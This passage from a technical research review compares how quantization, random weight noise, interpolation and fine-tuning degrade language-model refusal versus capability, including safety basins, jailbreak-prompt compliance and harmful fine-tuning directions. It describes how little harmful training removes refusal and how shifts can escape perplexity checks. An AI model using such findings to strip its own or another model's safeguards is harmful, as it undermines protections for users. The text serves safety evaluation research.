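### Changing the pattern and keeping the size

Each model might have its own tendency, so that any change of this size pushes Qwen2.5-3B towards compliance and Llama-3.2-3B towards refusal, or each shift might depend on the particular errors that rounding introduced. To find out which, Kaya built artificial errors of the same size.

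If W is a weight matrix and Q(W) its rounded version, the rounding error is

E = Q(W) − W

and adding E to W gives back the 4-bit model. Replacing E with something else gives a matched perturbation. Suppose four neighbouring weights have errors of +3, −1, 0 and +2 in some small unit. The artificial versions would look like this:

| Version | Errors | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image, W − E | −3, +1, 0, −2 | the sign of every error |
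| Shuffled | 0, +3, +2, −1 | which weight gets which error |
| Gaussian | four random numbers with the same norm | everything except the size |
| Half size, W + ½E | +1.5, −0.5, 0, +1 | only the size |

In the real experiment, the shuffling took place within each group of 64 weights, and the Gaussian noise matched the norm of each row of the matrix. Kaya made three shuffled and three Gaussian versions of each model, and tested each model only where it had shown a shift. As a check, a 16-bit model with E added in full reproduced both shifts closely. The results, as changes in compliance in percentage points, were as follows:

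| Change added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error, added at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Mean of the six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
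| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random errors cause an average shift close to zero in both models, and the mirror image reverses the sign of both estimated shifts. If any disturbance made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant, the random errors and the mirror image should have done so too. Kaya concludes that both shifts are specific to the rounding error.

The conclusion is firmer for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama. For Llama, averaging the effects of the error and its mirror image gives (−10.3 + 3.7)/2 = −3.3 points, so about a third of the shift does not depend on the error's sign. Llama's three shuffled errors average −4.8 points, nearly half of the real shift, while its three Gaussian errors average +2.5. Llama may therefore shift somewhat towards refusal under errors that have the typical values of rounding errors, regardless of which weights they affect.

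"Specific to the rounding error" also means only that this error pushes in this direction, not that rounding errors generally harm refusal more than random ones do. Llama's six random results have a standard deviation of about 5.0 points. If the results follow a bell curve, a seventh would fall between about −15 and +13 points 95% of the time, and the real shift of −10.3 is well inside that range. For Qwen2.5-3B the range is about −5.4 to +6.2, and the real shift is right at the edge.

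The study's uncertainty intervals account for variation in the choice of prompts but not in the choice of random errors, so they make the contrast between real and random errors look sharper than six draws can establish. Each rounding error may in effect be one more draw from a wide distribution. That would fit the third view well, since nobody could then use the sign of one model's shift to predict the sign of the next model's.

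### Half and double errors

The half-size and double-size versions, together with the mirror image, lie on one straight line through weight space:

W + aE

with a = −1 for the mirror image, 0 for the original and 1 for the 4-bit model. Along this line, compliance changed steadily and almost in proportion to a. The fitted slope was +4.6 points per unit of a for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama-3.2-3B.

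Half the error gave about half the −10.3-point shift, and the opposite error reversed it. This dose response is good evidence that the error causes the shift, because a fluke of a few unstable replies would not be expected to produce that pattern. The double-size errors provide weaker evidence because they do much more general damage, raising perplexity by 135% in Qwen2.5-3B and 25% in Llama.

The half-size Llama is more troubling for anyone who checks models before release. Its perplexity rose by only about 0.5%, which a routine check would probably miss, yet its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. A shift towards compliance could, in principle, be just as hard to detect from perplexity.

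### Other rounding methods

If the particular error decides the outcome, rounding the same model in another way should give another result, even at about the same number of bits. Kaya tested this in the two cells of the experiment that had shown a shift:

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Default rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | (copy did not work) | −5.2 |
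| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not in Llama, while MXFP4 reproduced it in Llama but not in Qwen2.5-3B. Q4_K_M, the GGUF format, shifted neither model significantly. Its larger number of bits does not explain this for Qwen2.5-3B, because default rounding in groups of 32 uses as many bits per weight and still raised harmful continuations by 4.1 points.

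The errors barely resemble one another. In Llama, the median cosine with the default error was 0.32 for the GPTQ error and 0.07, or nearly perpendicular, for the MXFP4 error. If only the part shared with the default error mattered, MXFP4 should have changed Llama's compliance by less than a point. Instead, compliance changed by 16 points, in the same direction as under the default error and GPTQ. Llama's tendency to refuse more under several unrelated errors is the best evidence in the study that a model can be predisposed to shift in a particular direction, and it counts somewhat against the strictest form of the third view.

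### Movement along the refusal direction

Kaya also looked for the shifts inside the models by projecting each model's internal state onto the refusal direction. This gives a single number, and a higher number should go with more refusal. Kaya predicted that rounding would lower the number in Qwen2.5-3B and raise it in Llama-3.2-3B when each model starts to generate its reply.

The projection fell by 0.80 in Qwen2.5-3B and rose by 0.13 in Llama. In each model, the mirror image of the error moved the projection in the opposite direction. The drop in Qwen2.5-3B also grew with the size of the error, from 0.36 at half the original size to 2.16 at double.

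But the projection is a poor guide to behaviour. In Qwen2.5-3B, one Gaussian error lowered it by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, but neither made the model more compliant. The default 4-bit copy lowered it by 1.42 on the jailbreak prompts, and compliance on those prompts did not rise either. Across 15 versions of Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation between the change in projection and the change in compliance was −0.44 and not significant. Across 14 versions of Llama it was −0.54 and just significant, but the double-size error, which made Llama refuse most, moved the projection towards compliance.

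So refusal can depend on a direction in the activations even when the average movement along it doesn't predict which copies will behave differently. This may be because a reply changes only when the model is close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a large average movement has little effect if few prompts are near that boundary.

### What a flat basin predicts

On average, the random errors had almost no effect on refusal, which seems to support the safety basin. Their relative size was about 9%, well within the distances that Peng and colleagues sampled. If refusal is flat at those distances, random errors should have no average effect.

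A slope would give the same average, however. If S(W) is the expected compliance rate at weights W, and S is smooth, then for a small error

S(W + E) ≈ S(W) + g·E + ½·EᵀHE

where g holds the slope of S for each weight and H its curvature. A random error is as likely to be E as −E, so the slope term cancels in the average over many errors, however steep the slope is. Only the curvature term is left. A mean near zero therefore shows that compliance does not curve much around the original weights, and says nothing about whether it is flat.

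Two other observations can distinguish a flat region from a slope. In a flat region, single random errors should differ only by chance, and scaling an error up should make no difference until the region's edge. Given how many prompts changed their label, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 2 points between random errors in either model. The observed value was 2.1 for Qwen2.5-3B, as expected in a flat region, but 5.0 for Llama. Both models also had a clear slope when the real rounding error was scaled.

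The region is not flat for Llama on jailbreak prompts. For Qwen2.5-3B with a compliant opening, it looks flat in random directions but slopes along at least one direction, the one in which rounding moved the weights.

This does not contradict Peng and colleagues, who used plain harmful requests. Kaya also ran the 562 requests with no opening supplied, which is close to their test. In that condition, rounding to 4 bits changed the rate of harmful replies from 1.6% to 4.3% in Qwen2.5-3B, from 6.4% to 4.4% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.4% to 0.5% in Qwen3-4B. Each point of a safety landscape is based on 80 replies, so the largest of these changes would affect about two of them, and the plot would look flat.

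Plain requests also leave little room for refusal to rise. A model that already refuses 98% of them can gain at most 2 points but lose up to 98, so errors that strengthen refusal hardly show in the average. This may be one reason audits based on plain requests mostly report losses. Llama complied with 45% of the jailbreak prompts, so its refusal rate on those had room to rise or fall.

### Variation between random draws

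A separate noise experiment suggests that refusal varies more than capability from one random seed to the next. Badkur and Dak added Gaussian noise to each weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated the test with different seeds. At σ = 0.2, the model kept 82.2% of its original score on IFEval, which checks whether replies follow explicit instructions such as a word limit, but only 45.1% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. If σ is relative to each matrix's typical weight size, this noise is about twice as large as a 4-bit rounding error.

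The gap between instruction-following and mathematics already complicates any general ranking of safety against capability. If refusal had kept 60% of its original rate, for example, it would have failed before instruction-following but after mathematics.

Badkur and Dak report that the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation between seeds divided by the mean) was 67.6% for refusal and less than 13% for the skills. So one noisy copy of the model could refuse far more often than another with the same amount of noise, while their skill scores stayed fairly close. Researchers who test a single random direction could therefore see refusal fail first, then see the reverse when they repeat the study with a new seed.

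The size of the swings depends on which rate the coefficient describes. If it describes the refusal rate, the mean cannot be much above 70%, because a rate capped at 100% cannot vary that much around a higher mean. Noise would then have removed a substantial share of the model's refusals on average, with very uneven results between seeds. If it describes the compliance rate, the swings could be trivial. A compliance rate of 3% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points has a coefficient of 67%, but the same replies counted as a refusal rate of 97% have a coefficient of about 2%.

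## Whether the safety and capability scores can be compared

Researchers compare safety and capability curves to see which fails first, but they have usually used different kinds of score for the two, so some of the gap between the curves may come from the scoring. Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both added random noise to the weights of chat models, but they disagree about whether only safety has a basin. The choice of score may explain why.

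### Is the basin unique to safety?

Peng and colleagues compared their steep safety curve with three gradual MMLU curves and concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. Others have since treated this contrast as settled. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes models as essentially either safe or unsafe, and infers that fine-tuning can destroy safety suddenly, while capability losses are usually gradual and recoverable. If so, a developer would see a model's capability declining in time to react, but would get no such warning before the model stopped refusing harmful requests.

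Chen and colleagues found basins for knowledge, mathematics and programming as well, and they attribute the disagreement mainly to the type of score. For a generation-based score, the model writes an answer and a judge marks it right or wrong. A likelihood-based score instead uses the probabilities the model gives to fixed text. Chen and colleagues describe the earlier MMLU scores as likelihood-based. When they ran a likelihood-based test on Qwen2.5-7B, they also got a smooth curve with no basin.

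An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of score can differ for the same model. Suppose that noise steadily lowers the probability that the model opens its reply with a refusal, and that the model always picks the more probable of two openings:

| Noise level | Probability of a refusing opening | Log-likelihood | Written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | −0.05 | refuses |
| 1 | 85% | −0.16 | refuses |
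| 2 | 75% | −0.29 | refuses |
| 3 | 65% | −0.43 | refuses |
| 4 | 55% | −0.60 | refuses |
| 5 | 45% | −0.80 | complies |

The log-likelihood falls at every step, but the model keeps refusing until the probability drops below 50%.

The score on a whole test adds up many such switches. It stays flat and then drops steeply if most requests switch at about the same noise level, but falls gradually if they switch at very different levels. Right-or-wrong scoring can therefore produce a basin, but does not always do so. Chen and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-0.5B in the same way as the larger models, and its curves were smooth and did not resemble basins.

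For the same reason, Peng and colleagues' explanation of the MMLU curves is incomplete. They do not state how they scored the test. The usual likelihood-based method takes the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's choice, so each question still counts as right or wrong. If they used this method, the gradual curves need a further explanation. LLaMA2-7B-chat may have been barely able to answer many of the questions, so its answers to different questions changed at very different noise levels. Another possible explanation is that comparing letters always produces an answer, even from a model that can no longer write, so the score levels off near chance instead of dropping to zero.

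Always picking the most probable word also hides small probabilities of compliance. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2-7B 50 plain AdvBench requests, with some randomness in its choice of words. On a single try, a judge model found no harmful answers. When they repeated each request 100 times, it found a harmful answer for half of the requests. If every try has the same probability p of a harmful answer, the probability of at least one in K tries is

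1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

which reaches 50% at K = 100 when p is about 0.7%. A model can therefore appear perfectly safe on a safety landscape and still comply occasionally in ordinary use.

### Whether basins are more than a threshold effect

Chen and colleagues argue that the basins reflect more than this kind of threshold. If the noise were just too weak to change which token is most probable, the noisy copies would give exactly the same replies as the original. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and nine noisy copies for a plan to break into a government database, always taking the most probable next token. The wording varied from copy to copy, but all nine refused. They use the term "semantic stability" for text that changes while its meaning stays the same.

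This is weak evidence, partly because it comes from one request. Also, all five noisy replies printed in the paper open with the same apology and the same statement that the model can't assist. If the opening determines whether a reply is a refusal, the noise was too weak to change what makes these replies refusals, which is what we would expect if there were a threshold. The noise also seems to have been mild. The paper gives its level as σ = 0.01, but in the table of raw scores the same model can no longer write working programs at 0.006, so the two figures are probably on different scales.

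The contrast between model sizes supports their argument better. The same scoring rule applied to all the models, so it alone cannot explain why only the larger ones had clear basins. Something about the larger models must make most of their answers fail at a similar noise level.

### How garbled replies count

The LLaMA2-7B-chat copies that Peng and colleagues tested at a = −0.5 and a = +0.5 answered the request for a virus tutorial with disconnected words and punctuation. A phrase search counts these replies as successful attacks because they contain no refusal phrase, although nobody could use them to make a virus. The same copies also failed the arithmetic problem. At that distance, both scores worsen because the model can no longer write coherently.

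Phrase searches can also produce the opposite error. Peng and colleagues found that the pretrained LLaMA2-7B, which has no safety training, seemed to refuse some requests when they used the chat model's prompt format. It was repeating the safety instructions in the system prompt, and these responses were counted as refusals.

Nguyen and colleagues show how large the error can be, though they tested jailbreaks rather than weight perturbations. They translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong, sent them to three models and translated the replies back. The attack success rate was 96.0% when measured by phrase search but 2.7% when measured by a judge model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. They read the 50 replies selected for scoring from one of the models, and 31 only translated the request back into English.

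Other scoring rules rate a collapsed model as safe. *AnchorRep* (2026), a study of defences that alter a model's internal representations, found that some of them reduced the attack success rate to 0% while the model produced garbled text. The study therefore also reports how often a model gives garbled replies to safe prompts. It identifies these replies with a trained gibberish detector and simple checks, such as whether one token makes up more than a quarter of the reply.

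As noise grows, the attack success rate should rise to 100% and stay there if it is measured by searching for refusal phrases, but rise and then fall if only harmful answers count. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the heaviest activation noise produced a slight fall of this kind under the HarmBench classifier. Kaya gave the judge a separate label for incoherent replies and did not count them as harmful.

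Garbled text does not explain the whole safety basin. LLaMA2-7B-chat still wrote fluently at some noise levels where it had stopped refusing, and Peng and colleagues found a similar basin when they replaced the search for refusal phrases with a safety classifier. The scoring rule matters most at the highest noise levels and in small models quantized to 2 or 3 bits, where models start to write incoherently.

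### Chance floors and starting levels

Guessing puts a floor of 25% under a four-option test, whereas a refusal rate can fall to zero. To put the two scores on the same footing, we can compare the share of each score above its floor that the model keeps:

(s − c) / (s₀ − c)

where s is the new score, s₀ the original score and c the floor. Suppose that MMLU accuracy falls from 76% to 66% and the refusal rate from 100% to 87%. Each has lost 13% of its original value. But only 51 points of the MMLU score were above chance, so the model has lost about 20% of its measurable skill, and skill has failed first.

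The correct floor depends on how the test is scored. If a model has to write its answer, a damaged copy may name no option and score below 25%. Subtracting 25 points would then overstate the loss of skill.

The rescaling that Chen and colleagues applied to their curves largely removes the floor if the noise is strong enough to reach it, but it also hides the original scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, these were 100% for safety, 88% for programming, 84% for mathematics and 76% for MMLU. The raw programming scores look less like a basin than the description of their plots suggests:

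| Noise level (thousandths) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming score (%) | 88 | 89 | 86 | 80 | 74 | 54 | 45 | 11 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues describe the values inside a basin as literally unchanged. Here the score declines gradually by 14 points before it collapses, so the basin's width is 0.002 with a tolerance of 2 points and 0.004 with a tolerance of 14. The collapse is steep, as they report, but the decline before it resembles the gradual one that Peng and colleagues described.

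The safety score stayed at exactly 100% up to a noise level of 0.001, while mathematics and MMLU kept their original scores up to 0.0015. If no drop in score is allowed, refusal failed before either skill, even in a model whose safety basin is as wide as its basin for basic capability. This is weak evidence about fragility, because a single lost refusal lowers a perfect safety score, whereas on MMLU the correct answers that the noisy copy gains can offset those it loses.

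### Easy refusals and hard tasks

Basin width also depends on how hard the test is. Chen and colleagues found wider basins on simpler tests such as MMLU than on harder ones such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They suggest that training reaches flat regions of weight space sooner for easy tasks. A simpler explanation is that a model's preferred answer to an easy question starts further ahead of the alternatives, so it takes more noise to overturn it.

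AdvBench is an easy refusal test for many models because its requests are openly harmful. On the 50 plain requests used by Nguyen and colleagues, with one try per request, the judge found no harmful answers from Llama 2-7B or Qwen3-8B, but found them for 24% of requests to Vicuna-7B. In Kaya's tests, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 6.4% of plain harmful requests but 45.0% of jailbreak prompts, which are harder to refuse.

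Comparing AdvBench with a programming test therefore means comparing an easy refusal task with a hard skill. This favours the view that refusal is robust, since its basin may be wider partly because the requests are easy. Chen and colleagues' experiment with three models that accept images suggests that the choice of test matters. Reading text in pictures had the widest basin in every model. The safety test, which paired hateful requests with images, had a narrower basin, as did the harder reasoning tests. Safety was no longer among the most robust behaviours, although the models had changed as well as the test.

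A fairer comparison would use safety and capability tests of equal difficulty. Researchers could take skill questions that the original model answers correctly 98% of the time and harmful requests that it refuses 98% of the time, then add the same noise to the model's weights. They could repeat this with questions and requests that the original model handles correctly 60% of the time. If refusal failed first at both levels, a difference in difficulty would not be the reason.

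### Answers that flip without a trend

Even a very small perturbation changes many individual replies. In Kaya's forced-start test, which supplies the start of a compliant reply, the judge's label differed between the 8-bit copies and the 16-bit originals for 3% to 10% of requests, without a clear shift in the overall rate. Between 65% and 93% of the replies differed in at least one token. Repeated runs of two of the original models produced identical text, so the software did not cause these differences.

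Kaya calls the share of changed labels churn and distinguishes it from the shift in the overall rate. If b requests draw a harmful reply only from the copy, c only from the original, and n is the total, then

churn = (b + c) / n

shift = (b − c) / n

| Copy of Qwen2.5-3B | b | c | Churn | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 29 | 25 | 9.6% | +0.7 points |
| 4 bits | 68 | 33 | 18.0% | +6.2 points |

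The 8-bit copy changed the outcome for 54 of the 562 requests, almost equally often in each direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the net shift would have a standard deviation of √54/562, or about 1.3 percentage points, so the observed shift of 0.7 points is unremarkable. For the 4-bit copy, the standard deviation would be about 1.8 points, so the observed shift of 6.2 points is hard to explain by chance.

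High churn is not evidence of a weaker model either. Two randomly sampled runs of the *same* 16-bit Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of the requests, and a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run disagreed on only slightly more, 19.4%. Kaya cites earlier work by Dutta and colleagues that shows the same pattern for capability, with quantized models changing individual answers while their accuracy stayed flat.

Churn can still bias a comparison between refusal and skill. Suppose that noise changes the outcome on 4% of the items in each of two tests. On a skills test where the model starts at 60%, it might get 2.5% of the items newly wrong and 1.5% newly right, for a loss of 1 point. On a refusal test where it starts at 100%, every change is a loss, so the score falls by 4 points. Refusal then looks four times as fragile, although the noise disturbed both behaviours equally often. The bias is smaller if replies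 to openly harmful requests change less often than answers on the skills test.

### One effect with three sizes

A mathematics answer matches the correct number or it doesn't, but whether a reply is harmful is partly a matter of judgement. Kaya measured the same shift between 16-bit and 4-bit models in three ways, again with the start of a compliant reply supplied. The results are in percentage points, where a positive number means more harmful replies:

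| Source of the labels | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Llama Guard | +11.0 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Human | +19.4 | +0.7 | −4.0 |

Qwen2.5-3B stands out under all three methods, but the largest estimate of its shift is three times the smallest. Much of the disagreement comes from replies that were cut off. Kaya stopped every reply at 128 tokens, and 85% of those from the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B reached that limit. Many opened with something like a refusal and had begun to comply when they were cut off. The judge tended to label a reply harmful only if it already contained harmful content, whereas under the human labels a reply was also harmful if it had clearly started to provide that content.

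Missed harm makes a measured shift smaller. If a judge catches a share s of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, in both versions of the model, then

measured shift = (s − f) × true shift

For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge flagged 21.1% of replies as harmful, compared with 38.3% under the human labels. About nine in ten of the replies it flagged were also harmful by those labels. This implies that s is about 0.49 and f about 0.04, so a true shift of 19.4 points would appear as about 9 points. The judge's measured shift of 6.2 points is not far from that, given the uncertainty in the human estimate.

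A cautious judge can therefore roughly halve the measured loss of refusal, while exact scoring records the full loss of mathematical skill. That would make refusal look more robust than it is. Phrase searches often err the other way, as in Kadadekar's audit, where they gave larger losses than the judge for the most damaged copies. Kadadekar flags any copy where the two methods differ by at least 20 points. A second language model in that audit mostly agreed with the judge, which suggests that the labels are consistent but does not show that people would agree with them.

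### Which gaps survive

The main studies differ in how closely their two scores match:

| Study | Safety score | Skill score | Same kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Phrase search on written replies, checked with a classifier | Three MMLU subjects, reportedly scored by likelihood | Probably not |
| Chen and colleagues | Written replies, safe or unsafe | Written answers, right or wrong | Yes, but of unequal difficulty |
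| Liu and colleagues | Two classifiers and a phrase search | Accuracy on 11 tasks, with a floor near 31% | Partly |
| Kadadekar | Phrase search and a judge model | Similarity to reference texts, and coherence | No |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Judge model on written replies | Correct answers to questions that combine several facts | Mostly |
| Abbas and colleagues | Harmful requests not refused | Preference for correct over made-up answers | No |
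| Kaya | Judge model, with human labels for one test | Likelihood of the original model's own replies | No |

Chen and colleagues found basins for several skills when they scored written answers, which contradicts the claim that only safety has a basin. The earlier evidence for that claim came from three multiple-choice subjects in one model.

The finding that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B lose programming before refusal holds, but only for refusal of openly harmful requests. Both scores come from marking written text as a success or a failure, so the type of score does not explain the result. But the comparison pairs requests that are easy to refuse with programs that are hard to write, so the result may not extend to requests that the models only just refuse.

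Mistral's narrow safety basin is harder to attribute to the choice of tests. An easy refusal test should make the basin wider, yet refusal failed well before general knowledge did. Garbled text is an unlikely cause because it would have lowered the knowledge score too. Garbled text and the choice of scoring rule also don't explain the loss of refusal that Liu and colleagues measured in 4-bit Llama-3-8B. The model still wrote fluently, and refusal fell by a larger share than skill under all three scoring rules, including one that does not count gibberish as harmful.

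## Whether the direction of the weight change decides what fails first

A width describes only one direction, and most of the widths compared so far come from random noise, which is spread thinly over billions of directions. Kaya's results suggested that direction matters, because reversing the sign of a rounding error also reversed its estimated effect on refusal. Moving a model's weights along a line towards another model's tests this more directly. Several groups have scored safety along such lines, but only some also scored a skill, which is necessary to tell which fails first.

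### Back towards the pretrained model

Moving a chat model's weights in a straight line back to those of its pretrained version gradually undoes safety training, along with everything else the model learned after pretraining. Peng and colleagues tested models along this line between LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-7B-chat. The two models expect different prompt formats, so the researchers ran the test twice, once with plain-text requests and once with the chat model's template. With either format, the attack success rate (ASR) was far lower for the chat model than for the pretrained one. With the chat template, the ASR also stayed at the chat model's level for some distance around that model, so the first steps back towards the pretrained weights did not remove refusal.

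With the chat template, the phrase search wrongly counted the pretrained model's repetition of the system prompt as refusal. The same error may lower the measured attack success rate of mixtures close to the pretrained model. It matters less near the chat model, which does refuse. Peng and colleagues did not measure any capability along this line.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, scored both safety and skill at nine points between pretrained and instruction-tuned models. Their main method follows a slightly curved path between the two sets of weights, but a straight line gave nearly the same skill scores. Their safety test was ToxiGen, which concerns toxic statements about social groups and does not measure refusal. The skill tests included IFEval (following explicit instructions), the hardest problems in MATH (competition mathematics),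 BBH (multi-step reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Gemma-3-12B gave these scores, in percent:

| Weight on the instruction-tuned model | ToxiGen | IFEval | MATH | BBH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 63.3 | 39.8 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 62.5 | 41.4 |
| 80% | 58.1 | 67.1 | 52.9 | 62.9 | 42.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 62.6 | 43.2 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 61.7 | 44.1 |
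| 0% | 43.2 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 54.3 | 42.4 |

The first step away from the instruction-tuned model lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score by 28 points but lowered no skill score by as much as one point. That step removed 65% of the ToxiGen gain from training after pretraining, but only about 2% of the gains on IFEval and MATH, even though those two skills also came largely from the later training and moving along the line undoes them too.

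The ToxiGen scores suggest that the test is not a good measure of safety, so this may not be strong evidence that safety fails first. Gemma's score stayed at 43.2% or 43.3% from the pretrained model to the halfway point, as it might if the model gave the same answer to nearly every question. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 82.8% to 58.1% at the first step and then hardly changed, staying slightly below the pretrained model's 60.3% for most of the path. This looks more like a sudden change in how the model answers than a gradual loss of safety. Hu and colleagues describe the test as one of toxic generation, but the usual version in the software they used asks the model to judge whether a statement is hateful. If they used that version, a slight change in the model's tendency to answer "yes" could alter many answers at once.

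### Towards three further-trained models

Chen and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B and followed lines towards three models that had received more training:

- Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official version for very long inputs. They treat its training data as similar to the original data.
- A version trained for one pass over Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies, which differs more from the original data.
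- A version trained for ten steps on harmful data from AdvBench.

To compare these lines with random ones, they gave each direction the length of a typical random direction:

δ = (θ′ − θ) / ‖θ′ − θ‖ · √n

where θ holds the original weights, θ′ the further-trained ones, and n is the number of weights. Position a on a plot then lies at a distance of a·√n from the original, or about 83,700·a for 7 billion weights.

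When the weights moved towards the official version, the landscape resembled the one for random noise, and the model stayed safe within the same basin. The basins were narrower and had steeper edges along the Alpaca line, and safety fell even faster along the harmful line.

The first version of the paper reports that the harmful line destroyed all of the model's capabilities: it replied with phrases like "Sure, here is" but gave no factual answer. If harmful training broke the whole model in this way, the result would be no evidence that refusal is especially fragile. The revised version reports that safety collapsed while the other skills stayed intact, which would mean that refusal failed first.

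The distances that the three models had actually moved suggest how both accounts could arise. For comparison, random noise of length 251 left Qwen's average safety score at 0.9 or higher:

| Further-trained model | Distance from the original | Share of 251 |
|---|---|---|
| Official long-input version | 152 | 61% |
| Alpaca | 3.14 | 1.3% |
| Harmful data | 0.071 | 0.03% |

The plot of the harmful line in the first version runs to a = 0.03, with labels 0.01 apart. The first label is at a distance of about 840 from the original weights, roughly 12,000 times as far as the ten steps of harmful training had moved the model. All skills may well be gone at that distance. If so, refusal fails very close to the original weights, and everything else fails much further out on the same line.

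The table also shows that distance alone predicts the loss of refusal poorly. The official version moved about 2,000 times as far as the harmful one and stayed safe. Its direction can't be assumed to be neutral either, because its developer may have repeated some safety training, which would have kept the far end of the line safe.

AdvBench supplied both the training data and the safety test for the harmful line, so the model may partly have learned to comply with those particular requests. This is unlikely to explain the whole collapse, because Peng and colleagues trained on harmful examples from a different collection and refusal of AdvBench requests still collapsed.

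### Similar data with opposite effects

A good way to isolate the effect of direction is to train on two datasets that are nearly identical except for their bearing on safety. Chen and colleagues did this with one set of insecure code and one of secure code. The AdvBench basin was much narrower along the direction from the insecure code, while the MMLU basin was equally wide along both.

This result is more informative than the one for the harmful line, because both datasets teach programming and neither consists of replies to AdvBench-style requests. If fine-tuning on code generally narrowed the safety basin, both basins would have narrowed. The MMLU widths are equal, so the insecure code probably did not just damage the model more overall.

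Peng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with LLaMA2-7B-chat. They trained one copy on 100 harmful examples and another on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples. On the 520 AdvBench requests, the first copy's attack success rate rose to 95.4%, while the second's stayed at the original model's 0.2%. A shorter training run doesn't explain the second copy's low rate, because it trained for ten passes over its data and the first copy trained for only five.

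They then plotted the ASR over the plane that contains the original model and both copies. The two directions, d₁ and d₂, need not be perpendicular, so they first removed from d₂ the part that lies along d₁:

d₂′ = d₂ − (d₁·d₂ / ‖d₁‖²) · d₁

and rescaled the result to the length of d₁. In this plane, the harmful training left the safety basin and the mixed training stayed inside it. The checkpoints that they saved after each pass of the harmful training lay progressively further from the original model, and the last ones lay outside the basin. Because of the rescaling, the plot doesn't show which copy had moved further. It does show that the same 100 harmful examples need not take a model out of the basin if other examples push towards refusal.

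Peng and colleagues also suggest that the way a model's safety changes under random weight perturbations predicts how easily harmful training removes refusal. LLaMA2 had a higher VISAGE score than Vicuna, and it complied with slightly fewer harmful requests after the same harmful training. But the gap was only 4 points after 10 examples and 1.3 points after 100, and both models were then almost entirely unsafe. Such similar results from two models don't establish that a wide or deep safety basin under random noise protects against weight changes in a harmful direction.

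### A corridor of safe weights

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, argue that safe weights form a narrow corridor. They take the difference between the aligned and unaligned versions of a model as the alignment direction, and obtain harmful directions by fine-tuning on harmful data. They then measure how far a model can move along each before its safety score crosses a threshold:

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
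|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

How far the weights can move before safety fails therefore depends strongly on the direction. Yang and colleagues follow the plotting method of Peng and colleagues, so 0.0099 probably means a change of about 1% of each layer's norm. Simple 4-bit rounding changes the weights about nine times as much, but mostly in other directions.

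Width is the greatest safe distance on either side of the model. Along the alignment direction, one side leads back to the unaligned model, where safety must eventually fail, so the large widths there may describe only the other side. Skill can fail on that other side. When Hu and colleagues continued past an instruction-tuned model by a tenth of the original weight difference, it scored 75.4% on IFEval and 55.1% on MATH. Continuing by the full difference lowered those scores to 10.3% and 0.6%. Yang and colleagues did not measure any skill along the directions they tested, so a model far along the alignment direction could count as safe and still be useless.

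Their description of the corridor also goes further than their evidence. They write that movement perpendicular to the alignment direction rapidly compromises safety. But random directions are also almost perpendicular to it, and safety holds across a wide basin when the weights move along them. In their measurements, the average cosine with the alignment direction was 0.0006 for harmful directions and 0.0085 for random ones, which puts both within half a degree of a right angle. Safety fails quickly only in some perpendicular directions, those that harmful training finds, so being perpendicular is not what makes them harmful.

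The exact widths are also uncertain, although Chen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both found the harmful direction far narrower than the others they tested. If Qwen's weights have a typical size of 0.02, the harmful training by Chen and colleagues moved the model by only about 0.004% of its norm before refusal collapsed. Yang and colleagues give a width of about 1.5% for a different Qwen model, more than 300 times as much. Different training methods, thresholds or units could account for the gap.

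Yang and colleagues used the corridor to design a training method. It splits each weight update ΔW into a part along the alignment direction and a perpendicular part, ΔW⊥, and penalizes the second:

loss = task loss + λ·‖ΔW⊥‖²

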